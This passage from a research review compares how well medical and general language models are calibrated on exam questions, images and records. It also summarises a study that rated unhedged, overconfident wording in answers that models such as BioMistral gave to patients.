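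| MedGemma-27B, Gemma-3-27B | yes | Finnish patient records | option probability | larger maximum error |
| MedGemma-27B, Gemma-3-27B | yes | tissue images | stated confidence | slightly worse |
| LLaVA-Med, Molmo | no | medical images | stated confidence | worse |
| MeLLaMA-13B, smaller general models | no | true or false statements | predicted probability | better |

In both exam comparisons between models with the same parent model, medical training lowered ECE by between 0.02 and 0.03. In the matched comparisons on other tasks, the general model did better. This may be because medical training prepares a model more for exam questions than for records or images, but the comparisons also differ in confidence signal and language. There are too few pairs to tell which of these differences matters.

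No published calibration results compare a general model with a medical model built from the same base model on the original English questions of MedQA or MedMCQA alone. The closest comparison is by Testoni and Calixto, who tested two pairs of closely related models. The medical model was better calibrated in one pair and worse in the other. Omar and colleagues tested an OpenBio model whose average stated confidence was almost the same for right and wrong answers, so it did little to distinguish between them.

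A cleaner experiment would train two copies of one model in the same way, one on medical text and the other on the same amount of general text, and then give both the same English exam questions. The copy trained on general text is necessary because further training of any kind might change confidence. If researchers recorded both token probability and stated confidence, they could also check whether a change in register affects one without the other.

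### Confident wording in answers to patients

Patients usually see sentences, not probabilities, so a change in wording may affect them more directly than a change in expected calibration error (ECE). *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (Doshi, 2026) compared three medical models with general ones on 200 real patient questions. GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 3.5 checked the answers for definite diagnoses, predictions or reassurances with no hedge, such as "might", in the same or a neighbouring sentence. On a scale of 0 to 5, they rated how much harm each could do if the patient acted on it.

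| Medical model | General model | Medical training | Change in rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral-7B | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | further training on papers | +0.20 (P=.008) |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | Phi-3.5-mini | further training on medical text, then fine-tuning | +0.26 (P<.001) |
| Med42-8B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | clinical instruction tuning | −0.09 (P=.14) |

Doshi suggests that models learn a confident style from medical papers but not from instruction tuning on curated dialogues with patients. In one example, a patient asked whether an antibiotic gel should already have cured her infection. Mistral hedged and recommended an examination, but BioMistral stated twice that the gel was not recommended for genital warts, which she had not mentioned.

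The ratings measure tone and possible harm, not how well the strength of a model's wording matches its accuracy. A flat statement counts as an overconfident assertion even if it is correct. BioMistral could therefore sound more certain than a general model and still have better-calibrated letter probabilities on exam questions, as it did compared with its parent model.

The link to the kind of training is tentative. The three raters agreed poorly on this category, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. None of the pairs is an exact match. BioMistral is based on Mistral Instruct 0.1 but paired with version 0.3, and Med42 is based on Llama 3 but paired with Llama 3.1. OpenBioLLM and Phi-3.5-mini come from different families, and OpenBioLLM has about twice as many parameters. OpenBioLLM also had medical fine-tuning after its training on medical text,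 so its more assertive wording could have come from either stage.
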